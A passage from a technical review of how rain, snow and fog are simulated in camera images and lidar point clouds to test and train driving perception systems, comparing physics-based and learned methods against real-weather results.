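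Training on rendered rain helped somewhat on the real images. Halder and colleagues further trained networks on 1,000 rendered images at each of 25, 50, 75 and 100 mm/h, in that order. The detector Faster R-CNN improved from 10.1 to 11.6 mAP in real nuScenes rain, which closed about a sixth of the gap to its score in clear weather. The pixel classifier PSPNet improved from 18.7 to 25.6 AP but lost 1.8 points in clear weather. Tremblay and colleagues later reported relative gains of 21 percent for detection, 37 percent for pixel classification and 8 percent for distance estimation.

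Oddly, PSPNet gained 6.9 points in real rain without visible streaks but only 2 points in rendered rain of 100 mm/h, the kind it had trained on. There were only 25 real images, so the difference may be due to chance. Or the streaks may have acted as a general disturbance that made the network rely less on fine detail. If so, a disturbance unlike rain should help too.

### The Tübingen comparison with plain noise

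*Towards Robust CNN-based Object Detection through Augmentation with Synthetic Rain Variations*, by Volk, Müller and colleagues, simulates falling rain with a program that Dennis Hospach and others at the University of Tübingen published in 2016. The program reconstructs the scene from stereo images, spreads drops through the space in front of the camera and draws each one as a thin, white, partly transparent triangle. It ignores refraction because its developers expected the visible difference to be minimal.

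They first checked the program against real rain. They filmed a richly textured scene in rain that averaged 52 mm/h over 15 minutes, and filmed it again immediately after the rain stopped. The program then added rain to the second recording. As a measure of the effect, they used Harris features, which are corner-like points that software can find again in another picture of the same scene. For seven frames from each recording, they counted how many of the 20 best features matched a clean reference picture:

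| Recording | Correct matches out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No rain | 16.27 |
| Real rain, 52 mm/h | 15.71 |
| Simulated, 40 mm/h | 15.57 |
| Simulated, 70 mm/h | 13.86 |
| Simulated, 100 mm/h | 13.14 |

This comparison is better controlled than the one with nuScenes, since the scene, the camera and presumably the wet ground stayed the same. But the effect is small: over seven frames, real rain removed about 4 of 114 matches, and simulated rain of 40 mm/h removed about 5. Interpolating between the simulated rates gives a loss of about 10 matches at 52 mm/h, about two and a half times the real loss. The simulation may be too harsh, or the rain may have been lighter during those frames than its 15-minute average. Volk and colleagues report close agreement in two further recordings at other intensities.

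The small effect of real rain matters more than the match. Although 52 mm/h is heavy rain, the drops in the air hardly disturbed the features. The group had concluded in earlier work that falling rain does not affect the detection of objects or traffic signs unless it is extremely violent.

In their main experiment, Volk and colleagues added falling rain and windshield drops to 468 KITTI images and changed their brightness. They varied the slant of the rain, its rate from 0 to 80 mm/h, and the brightness from 25 to 200 percent of the original. The detector Faster R-CNN scored 50.4 percent AP on the unchanged images, 41.5 percent on average over all settings, and 2.9 percent in the worst case. Another detector, YOLOv3, fell from 48.4 percent to 0.2 percent in its worst case. Both worst cases combined a rate of 80 mm/h with 25 percent brightness, so rain alone did not cause these low scores.

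Halder's program keeps the average brightness constant, as if the camera could always compensate for changes in light. Volk's instead multiplies the finished pixel values, as if the camera didn't react at all, so this part of the simulation is a pixel overlay. A real camera compensates up to a limit, and doing so adds motion blur or noise.

The researchers also collected 2,062 images of real rain from their own test drives and from dashcam videos on YouTube. Faster R-CNN scored 7.5 percent AP on these. The drop from 50.4 can't measure the effect of rain, because the images also come from other cameras and countries. Comparing detectors with different training on the same real images is fairer. Each detector in this table trained on 6,800 KITTI images, and all but those in the top row trained on a disturbed copy of each image as well:

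| Disturbance added in training | Faster R-CNN, real rain | YOLOv3, real rain | Faster R-CNN, KITTI | YOLOv3, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 5.2 | 50.4 | 48.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.2 | 10.3 | 51.0 | 45.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 7.6 | 3.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 |
| Both kinds of noise | 10.0 | 5.1 | 49.6 | 39.6 |
| Rendered rain | 11.9 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 47.8 |

Gaussian noise shifts every pixel value by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white. Neither uses distances, drops or optics, yet Gaussian noise alone produced a gain 62 percent as large as that from rendered rain for Faster R-CNN and 70 percent as large for YOLOv3. This version of Gaussian noise also brightened the images by 10 to 50 grey levels, so some of its benefit may have come from the brightening.

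Training with rendered rain still gave an AP about 2 points higher than training with Gaussian noise. That is only slightly more than the variation of about 1 point between training runs in Mohamed and Huang's fog experiments. By another score, the share of correct detections among all detections and misses, Faster R-CNN did worse after rain training (34.6 percent) than after training with Gaussian noise (38.1) or no disturbance (36.2). Volk and colleagues prefer AP because overlooking an obstacle is more dangerous than reporting one that isn't there. The results therefore give modest support for training with physics-based rain, but they don't show whether streaks, darkness or windshield drops helped, since every rendered image could combine all three.

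### Drops on the windshield

In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 3-millimetre drop on a windshield 30 centimetres away appears 10 pixels wide, as does a half-metre-wide pedestrian at 50 metres. Unlike a falling drop, a drop resting on the windshield stays in place for the whole exposure and often until the wiper removes it.

Von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann (2018), in *Rendering Physically Correct Raindrops on Windshields for Robustness Verification*, calculated what such drops do to a picture with ray tracing:

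1. The program turns a stereo pair into a cloud of coloured points, one for each pixel, at the right distances.
2. It places drops on a virtual windshield. Each drop is a cap cut from a sphere, with a slope at the rim of about 87 degrees.
3. For each pixel that a drop covers, it sends a ray from the camera to the flat back of the drop and bends it by Snell's law, the standard formula for refraction.
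4. It bends the ray again where it leaves the curved front, or reflects it if the angle is too shallow for light to escape.
5. It follows the ray into the scene and gives the pixel the colour of the closest point.
6. It blurs the drops, because a camera focused on the road can't also focus on the windshield.

Each drop then shows a small upside-down image of the street, with the dark road at the top. In step 5, a ray that narrowly misses a traffic sign can be closer to a point on the sign than to any point in the sky behind it, because distant points lie farther apart. The program corrects for this by dividing each point's distance from the ray by its distance from the camera. The paper's printed formula for the height of a drop gives twice the correct value, because it multiplies tan(87°/2) by the diameter of the spherical cap's base instead of the radius.

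A drop's field of view is wider than the camera's, so some rays fall outside the photographed scene. The program fills those pixels from the nearest points it has. Rendering one KITTI image with many large drops took about 3 minutes on a desktop processor.

On 450 KITTI images, the simulated windshield drops reduced the score of RRC, then one of the best detectors on that dataset, from 81.8 to 80.6 percent mAP. The score fell by 0.9 points for cars and 4 points for pedestrians. Small objects were affected more, as expected from the 10-pixel comparison, but the losses were far smaller than in the rainy nuScenes images, which also had blurred drops on the lens, as well as gloom and wet roads. Such drops are therefore unlikely to explain the losses in real rain on their own, unless the lens was much wetter than the simulated windshield.

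### Falling snow and lying snow

The same group's snow program, discussed earlier for its effect on KITTI detection, works much like the rain programs. Von Bernuth and colleagues calculate the mass of snow in the air from the snowfall rate, using 0.47 grams per cubic metre for each mm/h of precipitation for ordinary snow and 0.30 grams for dense snow. They then divide by the mass of one flake to get the number of flakes. The paper gives that mass as 0.2 grams, which is probably a misprint for 0.2 milligrams, since a water drop weighing 0.2 grams would be 7 millimetres across. With flakes that heavy, ordinary snowfall of 2 mm/h would put fewer than 5 flakes in a cubic metre of air, instead of 4,700.

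The program draws each thin flake of light snow as a textured rectangle and each clump of heavy snow as three crossed rectangles. It moves them according to gravity, wind, turbulence and the speed of the car. To create motion blur, it divides the exposure into 30 moments and averages the results. During the default exposure of 16.7 milliseconds, a flake sinking at 1 metre per second falls 17 millimetres, while a car at 50 km/h advances 232 millimetres. Flakes therefore look like dots from a parked car and streaks from a moving one. The snow overlay in ImageNet-C does not account for the car's speed.

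The researchers photographed real snowfall and adjusted wind, falling speed and flake size by hand until the simulated flakes resembled the real ones. The resemblance is good, but they judged it by eye, using the same photographs they had tuned the settings to.

The simulated images have no snow on the ground, so lane markings, kerbs and dark tarmac stay visible in even the heaviest snowfall. Von Bernuth and colleagues mention another researcher's earlier attempt to add snow cover by whitening every pixel that is closer to the camera than the pixel above it. This roughly identifies surfaces that face upwards, but they call the results unrealistic. Like thick fog, snow cover can also make a metamorphic relation false, because lane-detection software is right to find no markings under fresh snow.

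### What 50 mm/h means on a proving ground

Physics-based programs take a rate in mm/h as their input, and test tracks with sprinklers quote one too, so matching the two seems easy. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, explain why it isn't. They cite measurements by the European project ROADVIEW at two facilities, the outdoor rain system of the German research centre CARISSMA and the fog and rain chamber in Clermont-Ferrand:

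| Facility | Rate set (mm/h) | Rate measured (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| Clermont-Ferrand | 17 | 19 |
| Clermont-Ferrand | 50 | 39 |
| Clermont-Ferrand | 101 | 83 |
| Clermont-Ferrand | 175 | 139 |

By the formula for the veil, a setting of 50 mm/h at CARISSMA would produce a visibility of about 960 metres instead of 700.

Even a correctly measured rain rate does not determine the drop sizes. Xia and colleagues found that sprinkler rain contained too many small, slow drops compared with natural rain. A 1-millimetre drop falls at about 4 metres per second, half as fast as a 3-millimetre one. At the same rate, rain made only of the smaller drops has six times the cross-section in the path of the light as rain made only of the larger ones. A camera would then record a thicker veil and fewer visible streaks.

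The rain also varied from place to place. With the facility set to drizzle, Xia and colleagues measured the size and speed of drops at 45 points in a test area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. The average rate along six parallel paths through the area ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h, so moving the test car sideways by a metre or so could more than double the rain in front of the sensor.

They propose to describe each path by an *equivalent rainfall*, the rate of natural rain that it best represents. At each point on the path, they sort the drops into a table of 32 sizes by 32 speeds and compare it with natural rain of the same rate, using more than 10,000 one-minute samples from a year in Zhengzhou. The comparison gives a realism score w, and the equivalent rainfall is the average of the local rates R, weighted by that score:

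R_eq = Σ wR / Σ w

If one point has 20 mm/h and a score of 0.2 and another has 10 mm/h and a score of 0.6, the equivalent rainfall, weighted by score, is 12.5 mm/h, compared with a plain average of 15. The figure comes with an uncertainty range, which widens if the rate fluctuates along the path, if the drops are unrealistic, or if lidar readings of a dummy 20 metres away differ from those in natural rain.

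| Path | Plain average (mm/h) | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.8 | 0.23 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.3 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.9 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.3 | 0.46 |

Xia and colleagues recommend paths IV and VI. Path V had the drops most like natural rain, but the lidar registered more points on the dummy there than in comparable natural rain.

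The method has not yet been shown to produce rainfall that affects a camera as natural rain of the equivalent rate does. Xia and colleagues compared the two using only lidar, because lighting, exposure and background also affect camera measurements. Their natural rain samples end at 20 mm/h, far below the rates at which Halder's streaks caused most of their degradation. Until someone extends the comparison to cameras and heavier rain, a camera test in sprinkler rain labeled "100 mm/h" doesn't validate a rendered image with the same label.

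### Splashes and reflections from a video model

*RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) takes the learned approach much further. It turns a clear driving video into one with rain, snow or fog and adds effects that the physics-based programs for photographs leave out, such as tyre splashes, reflections on the wet road, wipers clearing drops from the windshield, and snow on the ground.

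Such a model is hard to train because nobody has recordings of the same drive in both clear and bad weather. Ning and colleagues therefore started with real bad-weather videos and used image-editing software to make an artificial clear version of each. They trained an existing video model, Cosmos-Predict2.5, to turn the artificial clear versions back into the real videos, so the weather it learned to produce was always real. They then used the trained model to add weather to real clear videos, and trained a reverse model on the resulting pairs. The reverse model made more natural clear versions of the bad-weather videos, which replaced the artificial ones as input. The training used 7,000 bad-weather and 1,000 clear videos.

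RealWeather scored 4.99 out of 5 for realism, compared with 3.63 for WeatherEdit, a program that places rain and snow particles in a three-dimensional scene. The scores came from a vision-language model that was given real videos as examples and told to look for puddles, reflections and an overcast sky. Like the people in Tremblay's study, it favoured pictures that look wet. These scores can't show whether the drops are the right size or whether distant cars have lost the right amount of contrast. RealWeather's average is also so close to the maximum that the scale leaves little room to measure further progress.

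The original labels can be reused only if the model leaves road users where they were. Ning and colleagues added a training stage that rewards the model for doing so. Segmentation software outlines lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in the input and the output, and the reward rises with the overlap between the outlines. The average overlap increased from 0.54 to 0.69. Some mismatch is legitimate, since real snow hides lane markings and real fog hides cars, but the average doesn't separate these cases from objects that the model has deformed or removed. If a detector misses a pedestrian in a translated video, the tester first has to check that the pedestrian is still there.

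Users choose the weather with a text prompt that describes its type and intensity. They can't specify where puddles form or which surfaces the snow covers, and a phrase such as "heavy rain" doesn't set a rate in mm/h. A tester can therefore check whether a detector works on a convincingly wet street, but can't increase the rain in steps to find the rate at which the detector stops detecting a pedestrian 50 metres away. Halder's program can increase the rain in this way, but it doesn't make the street look wet.

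## Fog in lidar returns

Fog weakens a laser pulse on its way to an object and back. It also reflects some of the pulse, producing an echo that arrives before the object's. An ordinary lidar reports only one or two echoes per pulse. If the fog's echo is the strongest, the lidar may report a point a few metres ahead, where there is only fog, and none on a pedestrian 50 metres away.

The crudest way to imitate fog is to delete some of the points at random or jitter them by a few centimetres. These edits resemble pixel overlays because they ignore distance. If a tester deletes half of all points, a car at 10 metres and a car at 50 metres both lose half their points. Fog with a visibility of 50 metres would leave the near car's echoes at 30 percent of their clear-weather strength and the distant car's at 0.25 percent. Jitter roughens every surface, while fog leaves some points in place and moves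 others tens of metres along the beam. Mohamed and Huang describe more refined random edits, including one that uses exponential functions to set the chance that a point disappears or moves toward the sensor. They note that the results are reproducible only if the user fixes the random seed.

### The power that returns to the sensor

Many physics-based simulations go back to a model by Rasshofer, Spies and Spies (2011), in *Influences of weather phenomena on automotive laser radar systems*. They needed realistic echoes for a laboratory device that feeds artificial signals to a lidar. Their formula gives the received power P for each distance R:

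P(R) = C ∫ P_T(t) × H(R − ct/2) dt

C is a constant of the sensor, c is the speed of light, and P_T(t) is the power that the laser emits at time t after the start of the pulse. The pulse rises and falls smoothly:

P_T(t) = P₀ sin²(πt/2τ), for t between 0 and 2τ

P₀ is the peak power and τ is the time the pulse spends above half that power, typically 10 to 20 nanoseconds, in which light travels 3 to 6 metres. Light from the front of the pulse scattered by a farther droplet can therefore return at the same time as light from the tail scattered by a nearer one, and the integral sums these contributions.

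H describes what the pulse meets at a distance r:

H(r) = ξ(r) × exp(−2αr)/r² × target(r)

Here α is the extinction coefficient at the laser's wavelength, and the 2 accounts for the light's trip out and back. Dividing by r² accounts for the returning light spreading out. ξ(r) is the share of the illuminated area within the receiver's field of view. If the laser and the receiver sit side by side, ξ is 0 right in front of the sensor and rises to 1 within about 2 metres.

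The last factor depends on the target. A *hard target*, such as a wall, reflects the pulse at a single distance R₀, with a strength b₀ that equals its reflectivity divided by π if the surface is matt. Fog is a *soft target*, which scatters a little light back from every distance between the sensor and the wall. Its strength is the backscattering coefficient b. This report uses b and b₀ where the papers use β and β₀, because β already stands for extinction in camera images. Rasshofer's group estimated that b = 0.046/V, where V is the visibility in metres.

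### From a clear point to a foggy one

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, turned this model into a program that adds fog to clear-weather recordings. It processes each point separately:

1. The program reads the point's distance R₀ and its recorded intensity i.
2. It weakens the solid object's echo to i_hard = i × exp(−2αR₀).
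3. It works out the strength of the pulse from the clear echo, as C × P₀ = i × R₀²/b₀.
4. It uses this value to calculate the fog's echo at steps of 10 centimetres along the beam, and notes the highest value, i_soft, and its distance, R_fog.
5. If i_soft is greater than i_hard, it moves the point along the beam to R_fog and gives it the intensity i_soft. Otherwise the point stays where it is, with the intensity i_hard.

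When the program moves a point, it multiplies the new distance by a random factor between ½ and 2. Without this factor, all false points would lie on a circle around the sensor. Finally, the program stretches all intensities to fill the range from 0 to 255, because the Velodyne HDL-64E lidar that recorded the data adjusts its gain in a way the manufacturer doesn't disclose.

In fog with α = 0.06 per metre (a visibility of about 50 metres), a lidar receives exp(−2 × 0.06 × 30), or 2.7 percent, of the clear-weather echo from a wall 30 metres away. A camera keeps exp(−0.06 × 30), or 17 percent, of the wall's contrast, because the light crosses the fog only once.

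The fog's echo can be calculated from Hahner's settings (τ = 20 nanoseconds and b₀ = 10⁻⁶/π) if we assume that the receiver sees the whole beam from 1 metre onwards. Both echoes in this table are shares of the object's own echo in clear weather:

| Distance to object | Camera contrast left | Object's echo | Fog's echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 20 m | 30% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 30 m | 17% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
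| 40 m | 9% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% | 2.5% |

The last column rises because a distant object returns less light even in clear air, so the same fog echo is stronger relative to the object's return. The wall at 30 metres stays in place but has a much lower intensity. The pedestrian at 50 metres disappears because the fog echo is ten times as strong as the pedestrian's return, and the program moves the pedestrian's points to between 2 and 9 metres from the sensor.

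### The half-circle of false points

Hahner and colleagues noticed that false points in real fog do not surround the car evenly. One recording from Seeing Through Fog shows a road with a hill on the left and open space behind a guardrail on the right. The false points formed a half-circle on the right only. The hill was close enough for its echoes to be stronger than the fog's, whereas the beams on the right hit nothing solid nearby. When the researchers applied the program to a clear recording with the same kind of layout, it produced a similar half-circle. Random deletion and jitter can't reproduce this pattern because they don't account for what stands behind the fog.

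The distance at which the fog's echo becomes stronger than the object's depends on the density of the fog. With the same settings as before, the calculation gives these limits:

| Visibility | Fog's echo wins beyond | Camera contrast left at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 88 m | 17% |
| 100 m | 63 m | 15% |
| 50 m | 36 m | 12% |
| 30 m | 24 m | 9% |

In this model, an object just past the limit vanishes from the lidar data but is still faintly visible in camera images. A test that treats fog as a gradual loss of points would miss this sudden change.

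### Simplifications in the program

These limits are less certain than the formulas suggest, because Hahner and colleagues chose b₀ rather than measuring it. They set it to 10⁻⁶/π so that the intensities resembled those in real fog recordings from Seeing Through Fog, the dataset that also supplied their test data. Taken literally, that value describes a surface that reflects a millionth of the light.

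Because the program also uses the same b₀ for every point, a dark coat and a reflective road sign at the same distance disappear at exactly the same fog density. Both i_hard and i_soft are proportional to the recorded intensity i, so i cancels when the program compares them. A real lidar sends out the same pulse whatever the target, so the fog's echo is equally strong in front of both objects, and the coat disappears first. If the fog's echo becomes stronger than that of an average surface at 36 metres, a surface ten times as reflective would remain visible up to about 50 metres, and one a tenth as reflective only up to about 24. The program therefore probably makes pedestrians in dark clothes too easy to detect, and makes it too hard to detect licence plates and road signs, which Rasshofer and colleagues list among the objects that send almost all the light straight back.

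The foggy recording also has exactly as many points as the clear one, because the program never adds or deletes points. A real lidar loses echoes that are too weak to stand out from the receiver's noise. In real fog, a beam aimed at the open sky can also return a false point, but the program can't reproduce this because the clear recording has no point there to move. Dreissig and colleagues describe another physics-based method that compares each echo with a noise threshold and drops those below it.

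### Tests in real fog

Hahner and colleagues tested whether training on this computed fog helps detectors in real fog. They trained five lidar detectors on 3,469 clear-weather scenes from Seeing Through Fog and tested them on 946 scenes in light fog and 786 in dense fog. For the versions trained on fog, they gave each training scene a random fog density, from clear air to a visibility of 50 metres.

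They compared their program with an earlier fog simulation and with a simple filter. The lidar in this dataset records both the strongest and the last echo of each pulse. When the two differ, fog may have produced the strongest one, so the filter keeps only points that appear in both sets. It needs no retraining. The table gives the AP for cars of moderate difficulty in dense real fog, as a percentage:

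| Detector | Clear training | Clear training, with filter | Earlier fog simulation | Hahner's fog simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.0 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 45.0 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 43.0 | 43.5 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 38.2 | 38.7 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 35.2 | 35.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |

Hahner's fog gave the best result for all five detectors. The average gain over clear training was 2.8 points, with similar gains for easy cars (3.0) and hard ones (2.7). This is more encouraging than the camera experiments with Clear2Fog, in which training on computed fog alone brought no advantage in real fog. But here, unlike in those experiments, the training and test scenes came from the same sensor and labelling project, so fog was the main difference between them.

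The five detectors trained without fog averaged 75.4 in clear weather and 41.5 in dense fog on cars that were moderately difficult to detect. Training on computed fog recovered only about 8 percent of that difference, although some of the difference may come from the scenes rather than the fog. In light fog, the average gain was only 0.4 points, and two detectors did slightly worse than when trained without fog.

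The results for pedestrians were mixed. PointRCNN improved from 38.4 to 43.5, but PV-RCNN fell from 41.9 to 40.7 and Part-A² from 39.3 to 38.3. The dense-fog test contains 490 pedestrians, compared with 1,186 cars, and the researchers do not report how much results vary between training runs. A one-point difference for a single detector could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the car results, which were better with the same simulation in all five cases.

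The earlier simulation produced 69 percent of the average gain for cars, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on Hahner's more detailed treatment of the fog's echo. Similarly, plain noise produced most of the benefit of rendered rain in the Tübingen experiments.

### A simulation fitted to a fog chamber

The earlier simulation comes from *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset. Its developers fitted it to measurements in the chamber at Clermont-Ferrand. For each point, it calculates a maximum viewing distance from the recorded intensity, the properties of the lidar and the visibility. A point beyond that distance either disappears or becomes a randomly placed scatter point. (Dreissig's survey says that this happens to points below the maximum distance, which is presumably a slip.)

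This model does some things better than Hahner's. It can remove points altogether, and because the viewing distance depends on intensity, a dark coat can disappear while a road sign remains. Its weakness is that it places the fog's own echo at random instead of calculating it. When Hahner and colleagues ran both programs on the same scene, only their own produced the half-circle.

The chamber may explain why. According to Bijelic and colleagues, the 30-metre chamber is only 5.5 metres wide and 2 metres high, so most beams soon hit a wall, the floor or the ceiling. By the calculation above, at a visibility of 50 metres the fog's echo would be stronger than a solid surface's only if the surface were more than about 36 metres away, which is farther than the chamber is long. A model fitted to data from the chamber is therefore based on little evidence of what happens when the lidar faces an open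 field.

In a fog chamber, experimenters can vary the fog while keeping everything else the same. In the tests for *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, high-pressure nozzles filled the chamber until visibility fell to 10 metres, and the researchers recorded a Velodyne UltraPuck as the fog cleared to more than 300 metres. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) describes recordings of a fixed scene with several lidars, in fog with small droplets and fog with large ones. On one of these lidars, the researchers could also change the laser's power and the noise threshold, below which the lidar ignores echoes, to measure how much such settings matter in fog. Hahner's program has no noise threshold, so it can't predict how much these settings matter.

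### Droplet size and the fog's echo

The estimate b = 0.046/V assumes that fogs with the same visibility return the same amount of light. Shinde, Sharma and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection*. They calculated α and b with Mie theory for fogs with a known mixture of droplet sizes. Their strong advection fog, the kind that forms when moist air moves over a cold surface, has 20 droplets per cubic centimetre, with a most common radius of 10 micrometres.

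For this fog, both methods gave an α of 0.029 per metre, but b was 0.0202 with the droplet calculation and 0.0011 with the visibility formula. The fog's echo is therefore 18 times as strong with the droplet calculation, and the point clouds showed many more false points.

Both values of b are doubtful. Shinde and colleagues put a visibility of 40 metres into the formula, but an α of 0.029 corresponds to a visibility of about 103 metres, for which the formula gives a b of only 0.00045. The b from the droplet calculation may also be too high. Mie formulas usually express backscatter as if the droplet scattered equally in all directions, which gives a number 4π (about 12.6) times as large as the backscatter per unit of solid angle. The hard-target term b₀ uses the amount per unit of solid angle, so if the researchers did not convert between the two, they overstated the fog's echo by that factor.

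They then added each version of the fog to KITTI recordings and trained and tested the detector PV-RCNN++ on them. The AP in strong advection fog was as follows, in percent:

| Objects | Difficulty | b from visibility | b from droplet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Easy | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Cars | Moderate | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| Cars | Hard | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| Pedestrians | Easy | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Pedestrians | Moderate | 76.8 | 74.5 |
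| Pedestrians | Hard | 73.4 | 71.6 |

The paper's conclusion mentions a decay of about 10 percent for cars in strong fog. This figure matches the difference between easy and hard cars, not the effect of droplet size, which changed AP for cars by less than one point. The droplet calculation lowered AP by about 2 points for pedestrians and by 2 to 5 points for cyclists.

The small effect on cars is puzzling because, with Hahner's other settings, the higher b would make the fog's echo stronger than a car's beyond 28 metres instead of 55. A detector should then miss every car beyond 28 metres, unless the study used other settings or few of its labelled cars were that far away. The study also trained and tested the detector on the same kind of simulated fog, and it included no real fog. Droplet size probably affects the number of false points, but these scores can't show how much.

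### The same fog for camera and lidar

Clear2Fog uses the same visibility V for both camera and lidar, with an extinction coefficient of 3/V, and simulates the lidar fog with Hahner's program. This avoids the mismatch in the RoboDriveVLM tests, where the camera fog and lidar fog shared only a label such as "hard".

Using the same coefficient for the camera and the lidar assumes that fog removes near-infrared laser light at the same rate as visible light. This is reasonable for droplets much larger than the wavelength, but less so for the small droplets in some chamber fogs. An error in the coefficient also affects the lidar more. If α at the laser's wavelength were 20 percent lower than the visible value of 0.06, the wall at 30 metres would return 5.6 percent of its clear-weather echo instead of 2.7 percent, while the camera's figure would remain 17 percent.

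According to Dreissig and colleagues, lidars that operate at 1,550 nanometres seem to detect objects farther away in heavy fog than those at 905 nanometres, since they emit more power. Hahner's program can't reproduce this advantage, because more power strengthens the object's echo and the fog's echo equally, and the program only compares the two.

The distances used for the two sensors can also differ. Clear2Fog estimates distances for the camera image with a neural network but uses the lidar's own measurements for the point cloud. If the network places the pedestrian at 40 metres instead of 50, the image shows the effect of 40 metres of fog and the point cloud shows the effect of 50. Mohamed and Huang's detection experiments used only camera images, so they don't show whether such mismatches affect a system that combines both sensors.

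Venkatachalam and colleagues did test both sensors, pairing their three-colour camera fog with lidar fog from Hahner's program. Neither detector had trained on fog. The AP for pedestrians was:

| Visibility | Camera | Lidar | Combined, fixed weights | Combined, adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 75 m | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 50 m | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
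| 30 m | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adaptive version uses a small network that sets the weight of each sensor from the camera image around each detection. The network was trained on the same computed fog. The lidar's score fell by more than half and the camera's by about a seventh. The lidar's larger loss makes sense, but the size of the difference depends on both fog models. With Hahner's published settings, no lidar point beyond about 24 metres remains at a visibility of 30 metres, and a different b₀ would change that limit. The camera images lack the extra noise that would make faint pedestrians harder to find. A network trained on these data may therefore give the camera too much weight in fog on a real road.

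### FogDrive

FogDrive, which Panwar and colleagues presented in July 2026, avoids uncertain distances by using the driving simulator CARLA. It contains 666 20-second scenes, or about 133,000 frames. Each scene appears in clear air and in fog with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, using extinction coefficients of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre for both camera and lidar. The camera fog uses the depth formula with exact distances, and the lidar fog uses Hahner's program. The radar data have no fog because fog droplets barely affect radar waves about 4 millimetres long.

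Even with matching coefficients, the fog is less realistic in the camera images than in the lidar returns. Half of the scenes take place at night, when the depth formula leaves out the glow around headlights and street lamps. The lidar emits its own light, so its fog doesn't have this problem.

In the densest fog, the lidar returned almost nothing from beyond about 36 metres. Panwar and colleagues call this a physical limit that more training data can't overcome. However, Hahner's settings imply nearly the same distance, so the limit may come from the simulation rather than from fog. A real lidar in fog with the same visibility could have a different limit, and it would detect reflective objects farther away than dark ones.

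Because of this limit, the researchers tested 3D detection only within 40 metres. A detector that uses only lidar scored as follows (mAP):

| Training fog | Test: 165 m | Test: 100 m | Test: 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (165 m) only | 0.913 | 0.888 | 0.755 |
| Dense (50 m) only | 0.896 | 0.845 | 0.764 |
| All three, similar amount of data | 0.928 | 0.874 | 0.783 |
| All three, about three times the data | 0.916 | 0.892 | 0.758 |

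Training on a mix of fog densities gave the best score in every column, but the advantage was small. A detector trained only in light fog did almost as well in dense fog as one trained in dense fog. The test density mattered far more than the training density, which is plausible if dense fog removes the points a detector needs.

Training mattered much more for camera images. A detector trained on clear images scored 0.692 mAP in clear air and 0.561, 0.459 and 0.272 in the three fogs, from lightest to densest. Detectors trained separately at each density scored 0.693, 0.716 and 0.647. Defogging the images before detection helped less, raising the score in the densest fog to at most 0.438. Panwar and colleagues suggest that moderate fog can make vehicles easier to detect by hiding background clutter. The missing sensor noise may also contribute.

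Adding radar to a camera and lidar system raised its mAP by about 0.01 at every fog density, with the smallest gain in the thickest fog. This is a weak test of radar because the only radar faces forward and covers 43 percent of the labelled vehicles. CARLA also doesn't simulate how strongly different objects reflect radar waves.

Panwar and colleagues recommend checking any result from FogDrive against real measurements before applying it to real fog. The dataset has one sensor arrangement and no rain or snow. It labels only cars, vans and trucks, so researchers can't use it to test whether a detector finds a pedestrian at 50 metres.

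## Rain, snow and road spray in lidar returns

Hahner's fog program needs only one extinction coefficient because fog droplets are so small and numerous that their exact positions don't matter. A typical lidar beam widens by 3 millimetres per metre, so it fills a cone of about 0.3 cubic metres between the sensor and a pedestrian 50 metres away. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, that cone holds more than 100 million 10-micrometre droplets, but in rain of 10 mm/h it holds only about 74 drops larger than 1 millimetre.

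Drops close to the sensor matter most, because the beam is still narrow there and a drop covers more of it. The first 5 metres contain only a thousandth of the cone's volume. In the fog, they still hold about 110,000 droplets, and the combined echo is nearly the same from pulse to pulse. In the rain, only about one pulse in 14 meets a drop larger than 1 millimetre there. Rain therefore leaves most points almost unchanged and replaces a few with false points near the car. To reproduce this, a model has to place the larger drops or flakes individually.

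### Random drops in LISA

LISA, the program that the RoboDriveVLM tests used for lidar rain and snow, comes from Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*. It calculates the weakening of the beam as an average over all drops but uses a Monte Carlo method, which relies on random draws, for the echoes of individual drops. For each point in a clear recording, it works as follows:

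1. It calculates the extinction coefficient α from the rain rate, using Mie theory and the Marshall-Palmer drop sizes.
2. It weakens the object's echo to ρ × exp(−2αR)/R², where ρ is the recorded reflectivity and R is the distance.
3. It works out how many drops wider than 0.05 millimetres the beam contains, and gives each one a random size and position.
4. It calculates each drop's echo from the drop's distance, the share of the beam it covers, and the reflectivity of water, which is about 2 percent.
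5. If the strongest drop echo exceeds the object's echo, it moves the point to that drop. If both echoes are below the sensor's detection threshold, it deletes the point. Otherwise the point stays, with a lower intensity and a small random error in distance.

For snow, the program uses a different distribution of particle sizes. For fog, it leaves out steps 3 and 4.

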